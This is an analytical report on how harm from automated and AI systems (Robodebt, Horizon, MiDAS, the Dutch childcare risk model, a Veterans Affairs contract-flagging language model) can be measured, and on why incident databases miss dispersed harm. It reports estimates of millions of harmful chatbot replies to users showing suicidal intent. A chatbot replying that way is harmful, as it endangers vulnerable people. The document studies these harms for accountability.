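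The FDA does not verify adverse-event reports before it files them, and many are too brief to establish what went wrong. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using the product when the injuries occurred. That is a fair description of most adverse-event reports, but it does not show that the AI played no part in the injuries. Integra is in a good position to find out, because it can see which version each hospital had and whether the machine-learning function was on.

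### From refusals and missed cases to deaths

Investigators have not traced ten documented deaths to the software in any of these cases, so none meets EM-DAT's threshold for deaths. Its alternative threshold of 100 affected people is easier to reach. UnitedHealthcare refused nursing care about 34,000 times in 2022, and if nH Predict caused even 1% of those refusals, it affected more than 300 requests. That would count as a disaster only if a refusal is treated as harm in itself. None of the cases can meet the California or New York thresholds, because none of these tools is a frontier model.

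The absence of documented deaths is weak evidence that there were none, because almost nobody has looked for them. UnitedHealthcare refused about 31,000 more nursing-facility requests in 2022 than in 2019. Suppose one in ten of those patients, about 3,100 people, would have died within three months even with the care. Chance would typically move that number by about fifty. If the refusals killed one more patient in every hundred, there would be about 310 extra deaths, enough to stand out in a comparison with similar patients whose requests the insurer approved. These mortality rates are invented, but the calculation would be routine with real ones.

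Medicare has its members' dates of death but lacks a record of each request. HHS OIG has recommended that it collect these records, including the type of care and the contractor that made the decision. Medicare's administrators neither accepted nor rejected the related recommendations on nursing-facility denials. For nH Predict, the most important records are the notices that end coverage. In 2026, Blumenthal and his colleague Josh Hawley asked three insurers how many of these notices they send, after how many days, and how often a patient who wins an appeal receives another. Linking those records to dates of death and to the program's estimates would show whether patients fared worse when an insurer stopped paying on the predicted day.

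Researchers would also need a comparison that doesn't rely on one insurer's results before and after it adopted a system. Companies often create one unintentionally by introducing a system in stages. naviHealth introduced its system for managing home care in Georgia first and planned to extend it to other states during 2022. If hospital readmissions and deaths rose in Georgia first and then in each new state as the system arrived, a national trend would be a poor explanation. Hospitals could create the same kind of comparison deliberately by switching on a sepsis alarm one ward at a time, in random order.

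Device reports would be easier to improve. If the form required the software version, whether the AI function was on, and what it displayed at the moment of injury, the FDA could distinguish operations in which TruDi's machine learning was running from those in which it was only installed. The manufacturer would also have to report how many operations were performed with each version.

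## Government evidence: automated debt and fraud systems

A public inquiry can force a government agency to hand over the kind of records that insurers and device makers keep private. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme investigated an unlawful programme for collecting welfare debts. It obtained more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the opening of the commission's findings. Records like these make it possible to compare government systems ranging from plain accounting software to machine learning, and the best-documented harm involves the simpler systems.

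### Horizon, a comparison case without AI

Sub-postmasters run most British post offices as small businesses, and for years the Post Office made them repay any money missing from their branch accounts. From 1999 it kept those accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system that recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash a branch should have. Horizon did not use machine learning. Bugs made it show shortfalls that did not exist, but the Post Office demanded the money from sub-postmasters anyway and often accused them of theft or false accounting. More than 1,000 people faced prosecution and more than 10,000 are seeking redress, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*.

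Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, found that a number of senior people knew about bugs in the Horizon system but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in Morning Star, *Post Office Horizon scandal*, 2025). English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, so a sub-postmaster had to find a fault in a system that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could inspect.

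Without the bugs, Horizon would not have shown false shortfalls, and if the Post Office had told the courts about the bugs, many prosecutions would have failed. Under the counterfactual test, both the bugs and the Post Office's silence are therefore causes, and the same would be true if Horizon had been a machine-learning model.

The first volume of the inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, deals with what happened to the victims. Some had to repay small amounts, while others went to prison (Post Office Horizon Inquiry, *Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025). In March 2025 Williams had asked the Post Office how many people it knew of who appeared to have killed themselves because of a false shortfall. The Post Office holds a lot of this information because it handles compensation claims, according to Post Office Scandal, a website that follows the case. The inquiry counted at least 13 such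 deaths, up from the four suicides previously linked to the scandal. At least 59 more people had contemplated suicide and attributed this to Horizon or the Post Office (Mitchell, *‘Disastrous human impact’*, 2025).

This count will miss people whose families never made a claim, and it depends on somebody's judgment of why each person died. But it is based on named individuals, with the cause of each death considered separately. Thirteen deaths would pass EM-DAT's threshold of ten if they had happened in one event instead of over many years.

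### How Robodebt created debts

The Australian government ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019, intending to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they had understated their earnings. Under Australian law, the amount of an unemployment or student benefit depends on what the person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office only had the total that an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. If that total didn't match what a person had reported, the welfare department wrote to ask for an explanation. If it didn't receive one it accepted, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's real income in each one.

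Suppose a single woman earned $1,600 a fortnight from July to December 2015, then lost her job and claimed Newstart, the unemployment benefit, from January to June 2016 (all sums in this example are Australian dollars). Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments* lists the full rate that January as $523.40 a fortnight. Under the income test described in *Newstart allowance*, the documentation for a benefit calculator, the payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income between $102 and $252, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that.

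She truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights from January, so she was entitled to the full rate. But her $20,800 in wages, averaged over 26 fortnights, comes to $800 a fortnight. That income would have reduced her fortnightly benefit by $403.80, made up of $75 for the first band (150 × 0.5) and $328.80 for the second (548 × 0.6).

| | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight, July to December | $1,600 | $800 |
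| Income per fortnight, January to June | $0 | $800 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | $523.40 | $119.60 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,804.20 | $1,554.80 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $5,249.40 |

The department could add a 10% penalty, which would bring her debt to $5,774.34. The software produced a false debt even though the tax record and her own reports were correct. In the terms used earlier, this is a wrong output.

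Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, whose test case ended the scheme's legal defence. She had worked full-time for half of the 2011–12 financial year and then claimed a student benefit. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, says the department averaged her income over the whole year after she did not answer letters sent to an old address. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that her debt was invalid.

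This error would not have affected people with steady wages, but very few people on benefits had steady wages. Peter Whiteford, who analysed benefit records for the Royal Commission, reports on the website Austaxpolicy that at most 10% of recipients with earnings had a stable income over a financial year, and under 3% of those on youth payments did. More than 80% of those with variable earnings had some fortnights when their income differed from their average by over $200. In the upper band of the Newstart income test, a $200 error changes one fortnight's benefit by $120.

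### Clerks, software and the number of debts

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Each year its staff picked out about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for the exact dates of payments. The department planned for Robodebt to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. The designers left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Some debts went back five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact, so officials could have expected averaging to be used on most of the others.

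In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a ruling on the Robodebt class action, Murphy (2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. About 202,000 other members of the class action had debts largely based on payslips, bank statements and similar evidence. Murphy thought these members' claims were weak, so a Robodebt letter did not always lead to a false debt.

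Staff made the same mistake without the software during 2015, when they ran a manual version of the scheme and also relied on the tax data if a recipient did not respond. But clerks could not have made it nearly as often. At 20,000 files a year, they would have reviewed about 88,000 between July 2015 and November 2019. Even if every review had produced a false debt for a different person, about 345,000 of the 433,000 people would not have been affected. By this rough calculation, at least about 80% of them were affected because the scheme was automated, unless the department would otherwise have hired many more clerks. That seems unlikely, because the expected savings depended on not using clerks.

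None of that 80% required AI in the OECD's sense, because the software only divided one number by another and compared the result with a third. Robodebt affected 433,000 people, well above EM-DAT's disaster threshold of 100, but using a computer to apply a bad rule quickly was enough to cause it.

### What officials knew, and the compensation

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 left out averaging and the legal risk, and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected debts based on averaging in about 29 decisions, but the government did not appeal and kept using averaging.

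Murphy saw little evidence in 2021 that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Two years later, the Royal Commission had many more documents and found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the missing legal basis. It referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report was published in March 2026. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corruption. It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, partly because their admissions to its investigators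 can't be used in a criminal trial.

Officials misled the ombudsman, which strongly supports people who blame institutions. With accurate information, the ombudsman might have stopped Robodebt in its second year. But the deception doesn't explain the number of victims. If the scheme had reviewed 20,000 files a year, the same deception would have left far fewer people harmed.

The first class action settlement provided A$112 million on top of refunds. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) explains that the applicants no longer considered it fair after seeing the new evidence, and sets out a second agreement worth A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. The Federal Court approved the second agreement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and the lawyers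 expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028.

Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025) puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include debts the government cancelled before anyone had paid them. Refunds plus compensation from both settlements come to about A$1.34 billion.

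### The claim that Robodebt killed 2,000 people

The figure of more than 2,000 deaths that social media posts often attribute to Robodebt comes from an answer the department gave to the Australian Senate in 2018. According to McCutchan's *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*, it counts 2,030 people who died between July 2016 and October 2018 after the department had sent them a first letter about their income. The department sent 925,000 of these letters in that period. It had also sent a debt notice to 812 of the people who died, and it did not record anyone's cause of death.

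In any group of 925,000 people, some will die within two years whether or not they receive a letter. If the department sent the letters at an even pace over those 28 months, each to a different person, deaths could be counted for an average of 14 months per recipient. At a normal death rate of 1.5 per 1,000 a year, about 1,620 recipients would have died anyway, about 410 fewer than the actual total. At 2 per 1,000, the expected number rises to about 2,160, which is more than the actual total. Both rates are invented, but the small difference between them determines whether the letters appear to have caused hundreds of deaths or none.

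The 812 deaths after debt notices look more incriminating, but they have the additional problem that illness could have led to both the notice and the death. People who did not answer the first letter were more likely to receive an averaged debt, and seriously ill people are less likely to answer letters.

Jane Pirkis, a suicide researcher at the University of Melbourne, told McCutchan that about 6,500 people killed themselves in Australia during those months. If all 2,030 deaths had been suicides due to Robodebt, the scheme would have caused almost a third of the national total, which she thought unlikely. McCutchan rates the claim "false". "Unsupported" would be more accurate, since nobody has done the comparison that could refute it, but Pirkis's argument makes 2,000 suicides very implausible.

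There is much better evidence for a few deaths. RNZ (2023) reports that the Royal Commission found at least three known suicides that resulted from the scheme and was confident there had been others. Two mothers testified about their sons. A senator said in 2020 that at least five families believed a debt notice had contributed to a relative's suicide. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports that the departments investigated individual deaths but never used them to review the scheme as a whole.

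Researchers could still make a proper comparison, because the department had identified hundreds of thousands of people with discrepancies and wrote to them over several years. They could compare deaths among people who received a letter in 2016 with deaths over the same months among similar people who had not yet been sent one, provided the order of the letters didn't depend on age or health.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

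The US state of Michigan had already made much the same mistake, with a harsher penalty. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a rule-based automated system that searched benefit claims for fraud. One of its methods was to spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks. If the resulting figures conflicted with what the worker had reported, MiDAS sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the worker no longer checked. If the worker didn't answer by the deadline, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any human decision. The agency could then demand the benefits back plus a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

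The agency later reviewed the findings it had made up to August 2015. A widely quoted early result was that 93% of 22,427 automatic findings were wrong. The full review, finished in 2017, covered more cases:

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these rates imply about 44,000 false accusations. The state refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

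Cases with human involvement had about half the error rate of automatic cases. If staff had also handled the automatic cases and got 44% of them wrong, about 16,500 fewer people would have been falsely accused of fraud. This estimate is rough, because the cases that reached staff may have been different from the start. A 44% error rate is still terrible for fraud accusations, so the agency's procedures were also failing people whose files staff had seen.

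### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration, which pays parents an allowance towards childcare, used a machine learning model to assess the risk that applications were incorrect. The model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a risk score, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International investigated the model in 2021 and found that these officials received no explanation for the high scores. The model also took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority ruled was discriminatory.

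Officials, not the model, stopped payments and set the size of each debt. They followed an "all-or-nothing" reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, they had to return the entire allowance for the year. For example, if a family's childcare cost €12,000, of which the state paid €10,000, and the parents could show receipts for only €1,800 of their €2,000 share, they owed €10,000. A proportionate rule would have reduced the allowance only by the fraction of the costs they couldn't prove (€200 of €12,000), and they would have owed about €167. The all-or-nothing rule made this debt 60 times larger, regardless of whether a person or the model had selected the file.

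Officials also harmed families without using the model. In 2014 an anti-fraud team stopped the allowances of more than 200 families because they used a childcare agency it suspected of fraud. The national ombudsman criticised this in 2017 as disproportionately harsh. Officials treated many families as deliberate fraudsters over a missing signature or a small unpaid amount, and then refused them a repayment plan.

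In December 2020, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, parliament, the tax administration and the courts for violating basic principles of the rule of law in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, when the government estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. The government has since recognised more than 30,000 affected parents, each entitled to at least €30,000. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, again found failures in all three branches of the state.

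A fixed number of officials can check only a fixed number of files. Without the model, they would have checked other families, and the harsh rule would have ruined some of those instead. In that case, the model mainly changed who suffered, which is still serious if it sent more foreign nationals to be checked.

But the model could also have increased the total harm by selecting files accurately, because under a harsh enough rule, finding more minor gaps in paperwork does more damage. In an invented example, officials check 1,000 files, and 10% of all applications contain a minor gap. Random checks would expose 100 families to the all-or-nothing rule. A model that finds files with gaps three times as often would expose 300, and two-thirds of the harm from those checks would then be attributable to it. The real calculation needs the number of families the model selected and the results of a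 random sample.

In 2022 Statistics Netherlands made a kind of comparison that Robodebt lacks. It compared families affected by the Dutch scandal with similar families and found that, for most of them, being a victim had not increased the chance of a child-protection measure. Authorities had taken more than 1,600 children of affected parents into care, and many people assumed that the scandal was the reason, but using that count to measure the harm would be misleading. Because the finding is an average, it can't rule out that debt led to the loss of a child in particular families.

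### A language model that reviewed contracts

Language models have also begun to shape official decisions, though not yet as the AI-powered Robodebt that Goedecke predicted. In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a tool that an engineer at the US Department of Government Efficiency had built for the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool used a language model to process the beginning of each contract and flag those the department could do without. It labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable" in this way. It also valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

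These outputs are clearly wrong, and anyone with the contracts can check them. Their effect is harder to determine. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. But the department had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total and said that its staff reviewed such decisions. If it cancelled flagged contracts no more often than similar unflagged ones, the tool may have had no effect. Even if a flag did lead to a cancellation, it would harm patients only if nobody else took over the work.

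### How much of the harm needed AI

The false debts and prosecutions of Horizon, Robodebt and MiDAS did not require AI. Of the five systems, only the Dutch model involved a large harm that machine learning could plausibly explain in large part, and there the all-or-nothing rule determined how much each family lost. Robodebt and Horizon therefore don't prove that an AI disaster has already happened. This doesn't mean that AI is safer than plain software, because any comparable harm from language models would be too recent for a similar inquiry to have measured it. Williams published his findings on Horizon's victims 26 years after the system arrived, and the Royal Commission reported eight years after Robodebt began.

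The simpler systems still show what an AI system could do in the same position. Robodebt needed only a program whose output looked certain, managers who wanted savings, and people who had no practical way to object. A learned model could replace the averaging formula with everything else unchanged, and a tribunal would find its mistakes harder to recognise than the error of dividing annual income by 26 fortnights.

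Different records would isolate the software's part in each case:

| System | Kind of software | Records that would isolate its part |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Accounting software | Error logs for each branch, matched to shortfalls and prosecutions |
| Robodebt | Rule-based automation | The evidence behind each debt, and dates of letters linked to causes of death |
| MiDAS | Rule-based automation | Which findings a person reviewed, and how the agency chose those cases |
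| Dutch risk model | Machine learning | Why officials opened each file, its risk score, and the results of random checks |
| Veterans Affairs tool | Language model | The model's answer for each contract, and the reason staff gave for keeping or cancelling it |

Random checks would be the most useful of these for a system that is still running. If an agency chose one in every twenty files for review by lottery instead of by score, it could see how often its officials found fault with ordinary claimants, and how much more often they did so when the model chose the file. If families selected by the model later lost their homes or died, researchers could also compare them with the people chosen by lottery.

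## Whether existing records could show a dispersed disaster

An agency that opens some of its files at random can learn how its software affects people. Hardly any organisation publishes records like that, so people who want to know how much harm AI has done worldwide usually turn to public incident databases, which consist mostly of news stories. For most kinds of harm, a dispersed disaster probably wouldn't show up in these databases, so a low total would not be evidence against one.

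### How incidents get into the databases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, according to Mengesha and colleagues, who include the database's founder, McGregor. Most contributors submit an incident because they happened to read an article about it, though some also run searches. Editors then decide whether the article describes a new incident, and by mid-2026 they had recorded 1,460 incidents.

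The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups that mention AI into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. By mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents, over six times as many as the AI Incident Database. Part of the difference comes from double counting. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A death and a lawsuit over it a year later can therefore count as two incidents.

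The OECD also accepts that the monitor probably covers only some of the world's AI incidents, so its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* describes changes in media coverage, not in the amount of harm. Growing public interest in AI inflates the count, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that familiar kinds of failure also stop being news, and guesses that this second effect is much larger.

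Both databases organise what they collect around events. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident "eventy". Two years after its launch, the database had a backlog of submissions about AI problems that did not meet that definition. Under the current rules, set out in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an editor must be able to say what happened, to whom and in what setting, and the harm must be one that probably would not have occurred in much the same way without the AI.

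Under these rules, a study that finds a pattern of harm but identifies no individual cases is an "issue", a category for harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". This is sensible for a database of events, because the editors could not check every statistical claim about AI. But it means the incident count leaves out statistical evidence, which is usually the best evidence for dispersed harm. Even when events can be traced, a series of them can count as a single incident, so ten thousand wrong letters could add no more to the total than one dented car.

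The databases also make it hard to group cases by cause. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares four general collections and finds that none requires editors to record how the AI system went wrong. To check whether one faulty model caused the harm in fifty separate entries, a researcher would have to read the original articles.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. The ten thousand letters from the benefits agency could drop out at any of them:

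| Filter | What has to happen | How the letters could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody can tell that harm occurred | Claimants assume the decision was correct |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises an AI failure | The agency records the cause as "stale data" |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | The supplier deletes its logs before anyone appeals |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | Only the complaints office sees it |
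| Capture | The database picks up the report | The only article is in a small local newspaper |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The article gives a total but describes no particular event |

A case must pass all six filters to reach the database, so the losses compound. If half of the cases passed each filter, one in 64 would reach the database. If only 1% passed attribution but 90% passed each of the other five, about six in a thousand would.

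Nobody can correct for this by multiplying the recorded total by 64, because the losses differ greatly between kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues sort harms by how likely they are to be included:

- **Likely:** sudden, dramatic and obviously AI-related harm to articulate, English-speaking people with money or influence, especially in a regulated industry. Their examples are a chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral and a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates.
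- **Less likely:** harm that people can detect but have trouble attributing or disclosing, such as algorithmic bias that comes out in a lawsuit, or incidents that governments keep quiet for reasons of national security.
- **Unlikely:** slow, subtle and widely spread harm to poor or remote communities in unregulated fields. Their example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that marks down people from certain postcodes, until the lender replaces it without anyone having noticed the pattern.

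These lists are informed judgment, since nobody has measured what share of each kind reaches the databases. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the number of unrecorded cases from the overlap between two independent lists. If two lists of 100 cases had 50 in common, the estimated total would be 200 (100 × 100 ÷ 50). The method would underestimate the total here because both databases draw on much the same news. Newspapers tend to cover the same stories, and harm that no journalist hears about is missing from both databases.

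### Children's harms and company filings

Two studies from 2026 combined several databases, but even these larger collections have gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* took 1,143 of its 1,331 child-related incidents from the OECD's monitor, 47 from the AI Incident Database, and the rest from AIAAIC, a hand-curated collection of AI incidents and controversies. Sexualised images and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 of the incidents, and addiction or compulsive use for only 79.

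Slow harms such as compulsive use rarely produce an event to report, so this finding does not mean that sexualised images harm more children. Every case in the study also reached the public through an adult or an institution, such as a journalist, a litigant or a regulator, and none includes a child's own account. The study has no independent count of slow harms, so it can't show how many the databases miss.

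Companies could fill some of the gap by reporting their own failures. Those registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about risks that matter to the business, and can be held liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with what the companies involved had filed before and afterwards. In half of these cases, the company did not mention the type of risk involved either before or after the incident. Company filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as false information or security flaws, but for only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

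Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a harm gets into the filings when somebody can make the company pay for it. A driver injured by a car can sue, but harm to the public seldom gives any one person grounds to sue. Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a general warning that a chatbot may give false answers doesn't show how many people the chatbot has harmed.

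The comparison starts from incidents that were already public, so it excludes those nobody reported, but it shows that securities filings are a poor substitute for journalism. The filings also leave out privately held companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

### A handful of cases and four million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues estimate far more harmful chatbot responses to Americans seeking support about suicide or self-harm than any database count shows. They found only two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. The OECD's monitor had eight matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

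They then estimated the number of conversations in three steps:

1. They estimated how many Americans used chatbots each week, from ChatGPT's published user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who live in the United States. The result rises from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. It probably counts people who use several chatbots more than once.
2. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, that gives about 51,000 conversations a week at the start of the period and 365,000 at the end.
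3. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they took the share of harmful responses to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

Summed over each year, this gives the totals of 2.4 million harmful responses for 2024 and 4 million for 2025. The total grew by a factor of 1.67 while exposure tripled, so the rate per conversation fell to about 0.56 of its 2024 level (1.67 ÷ 3). The paper gives this figure as 0.55.

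The yearly totals hide a rise and fall. By the same figures, chatbots gave about 31,000 harmful responses a week in January 2024 and 29,000 in December 2025, but the average for 2025 was about 77,000. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike within a period.

All of this depends on several assumptions:

- The 0.15% figure from late 2025 also held in every earlier week, and for other companies' users.
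- Other chatbots responded as ChatGPT did and improved at the same time.
- OpenAI's tests, which used "challenging" conversations, represent ordinary ones. If ordinary ones are easier to handle, the harmful share is too high.
- Each of these users had one such conversation a week, with the default model.
- Teenagers and adults received similar responses, and so did users of ChatGPT and of companion apps. Most of the suicides in the news involved teenagers.

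Even the fall in the rate is uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation that allowed for errors of a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates. It gave a 59% probability that use had grown while the rate of harm fell, and a 10% probability that both had grown. In the remaining runs, the trend was too weak to classify. Their data supported no conclusion about the trend for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms or for deepfake scams.

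Most importantly, the four million figure counts conversations, not injuries. It counts a reply that merely failed to discourage suicide the same as one that encouraged it, and most people with suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. Suppose that harmful responses caused one extra death per 100,000 conversations, a rate invented for illustration. Four million conversations would then lead to 40 deaths, four times EM-DAT's threshold for a disaster. At one per million, there would be four deaths. About 50,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and chance alone would typically change that number by more than 200, so neither increase would be detectable in national statistics.

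### Thirty deaths without names

Suppose that researchers did have a full list of the people exposed to a system, and that 230 of them died over two years when 200 deaths would have been expected from the experience of similar people elsewhere. The relative risk (RR) is the observed number divided by the expected number, here 230 ÷ 200 = 1.15. The thirty extra deaths are 13% of the 230. This is the attributable fraction, and dividing both numbers by the expected 200 turns it into a general formula:

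attributable fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR = 0.15 ÷ 1.15 = 0.13

| Expected deaths | Observed deaths | Relative risk | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 230 | 1.15 | 13% |
| 200 | 300 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 200 | 400 | 2 | 50% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 10 | 90% |

An excess of thirty or more deaths would occur by chance about one time in fifty, so researchers would want to replicate it in another region. If they did, and the comparison was fair, the system would have caused about thirty deaths. But the probability that it caused any particular one of the 230 deaths would be 13%, unless something else was known about the case.

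In an ordinary civil claim, a family has to show that the system more likely than not caused the death. On the statistics alone, all 230 families would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the thirty deaths. If the relative risk were slightly above two, every family could win, although almost half of the deaths would have happened anyway. A court could instead award each family 13% of its loss. The company would then pay the right total, but most of the money would go to families whose relatives it had not harmed. For a regulator, thirty deaths are enough reason to fine the company or withdraw the product, even if nobody can identify which deaths the system caused.

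Evidence about a particular death can change the probability that the system caused it. If one of the dead had stopped buying insulin in the week her benefit stopped, that probability would be far above 13% in her case. The thirty excess deaths are also a net figure. A system that caused fifty deaths and prevented twenty would produce the same excess, and so could one that also hastened many other deaths that would have happened within the two years anyway.

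A journalist who blamed the system for one of the 230 deaths, picked at random, would be wrong 87% of the time, but waiting for a provable case would mean missing all thirty deaths it caused. The AI Incident Database has the same difficulty, because its editors ask whether each specific harm would probably have happened without the AI, and for each of the 230 deaths the answer is yes. Under the default rules in Atherton and McGregor, the study that found the thirty deaths would be classed as an issue, not an incident, though editors can make exceptions. A single family's public allegation could qualify as an incident more easily, because the database records allegations without trying to settle them.

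Small relative risks are also easy to produce by mistake. Confounding occurs when exposed people differ from the comparison group in another way that affects the outcome. Suppose seriously ill people die at four times the rate of everyone else, and make up one in ten of the comparison group but one in six of the people whose benefits stopped. That difference alone would produce a relative risk of 1.15, even if the software had harmed nobody. For the same confounding to produce a relative risk of two, more than half of the exposed group would have to be seriously ill, which researchers would probably notice. Confounding is also a problem when interpreting the deaths that followed Robodebt's debt notices.

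Confounding can also hide harm. If the exposed people were younger and healthier than the comparison group, the true number of expected deaths might be 180, making the excess 50 instead of 30. A larger study reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove either kind of bias. Researchers need to know how people came to be exposed to correct for it.

### Who has to report what

Reporting laws could bypass several of the filters, but the existing ones cover little of the harm in dispute. Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, while providers of systemic-risk general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish these reports. If the same faulty model stopped benefits in three countries, each country's authority could investigate its own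 benefits office without learning about the other two cases.

California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to report catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law requires these reports to be public, and neither requires an insurer or benefits agency to report harm from an ordinary risk score. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones.

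All these laws also depend on somebody noticing an incident. An office that wrongly stops a payment may not know it has made a mistake, and it would not notice thirty extra deaths among thousands of claimants unless it looked for them. Ezell and colleagues add that when developers keep their incident records private, outsiders can't analyse them or hold the company to account. Publishing records can make a practical difference. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

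A compulsory register has made it possible to estimate the crash rate of self-driving cars in the US. Since 2021 the road safety regulator has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes above a set level of severity if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. A crash therefore counts even if the software had just handed control back to the driver. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Over the same period, the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles.

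As with chatbots, the pattern is more harm in total and less per use, but here the simulation gave it a probability of 91%. The probability is higher mostly because the count of crashes doesn't depend on newspapers. The mileage is still an estimate from industry figures, and the register can't show how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same roads.

### What aviation and drug safety do differently

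Airlines have to report accidents, independent investigators publish what they find, and regulators know how many flights took off. Crews can also report near misses in confidence, so investigators learn about dangerous situations that hurt nobody. According to the AI Incident Database, which takes aviation as a model, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because of this constant reporting and investigation.

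Drug safety is a better model for dispersed harm than air safety. An air crash is obvious, but a dangerous drug affects scattered patients, often by giving them illnesses that many people get anyway. Doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it, and manufacturers have to pass on the reports they receive. Analysts then look for reactions that are unusually common among the reports for one drug. If liver failure accounts for 5% of the reports about a new drug and 1% of those about all others, they have reason to investigate but not yet proof.

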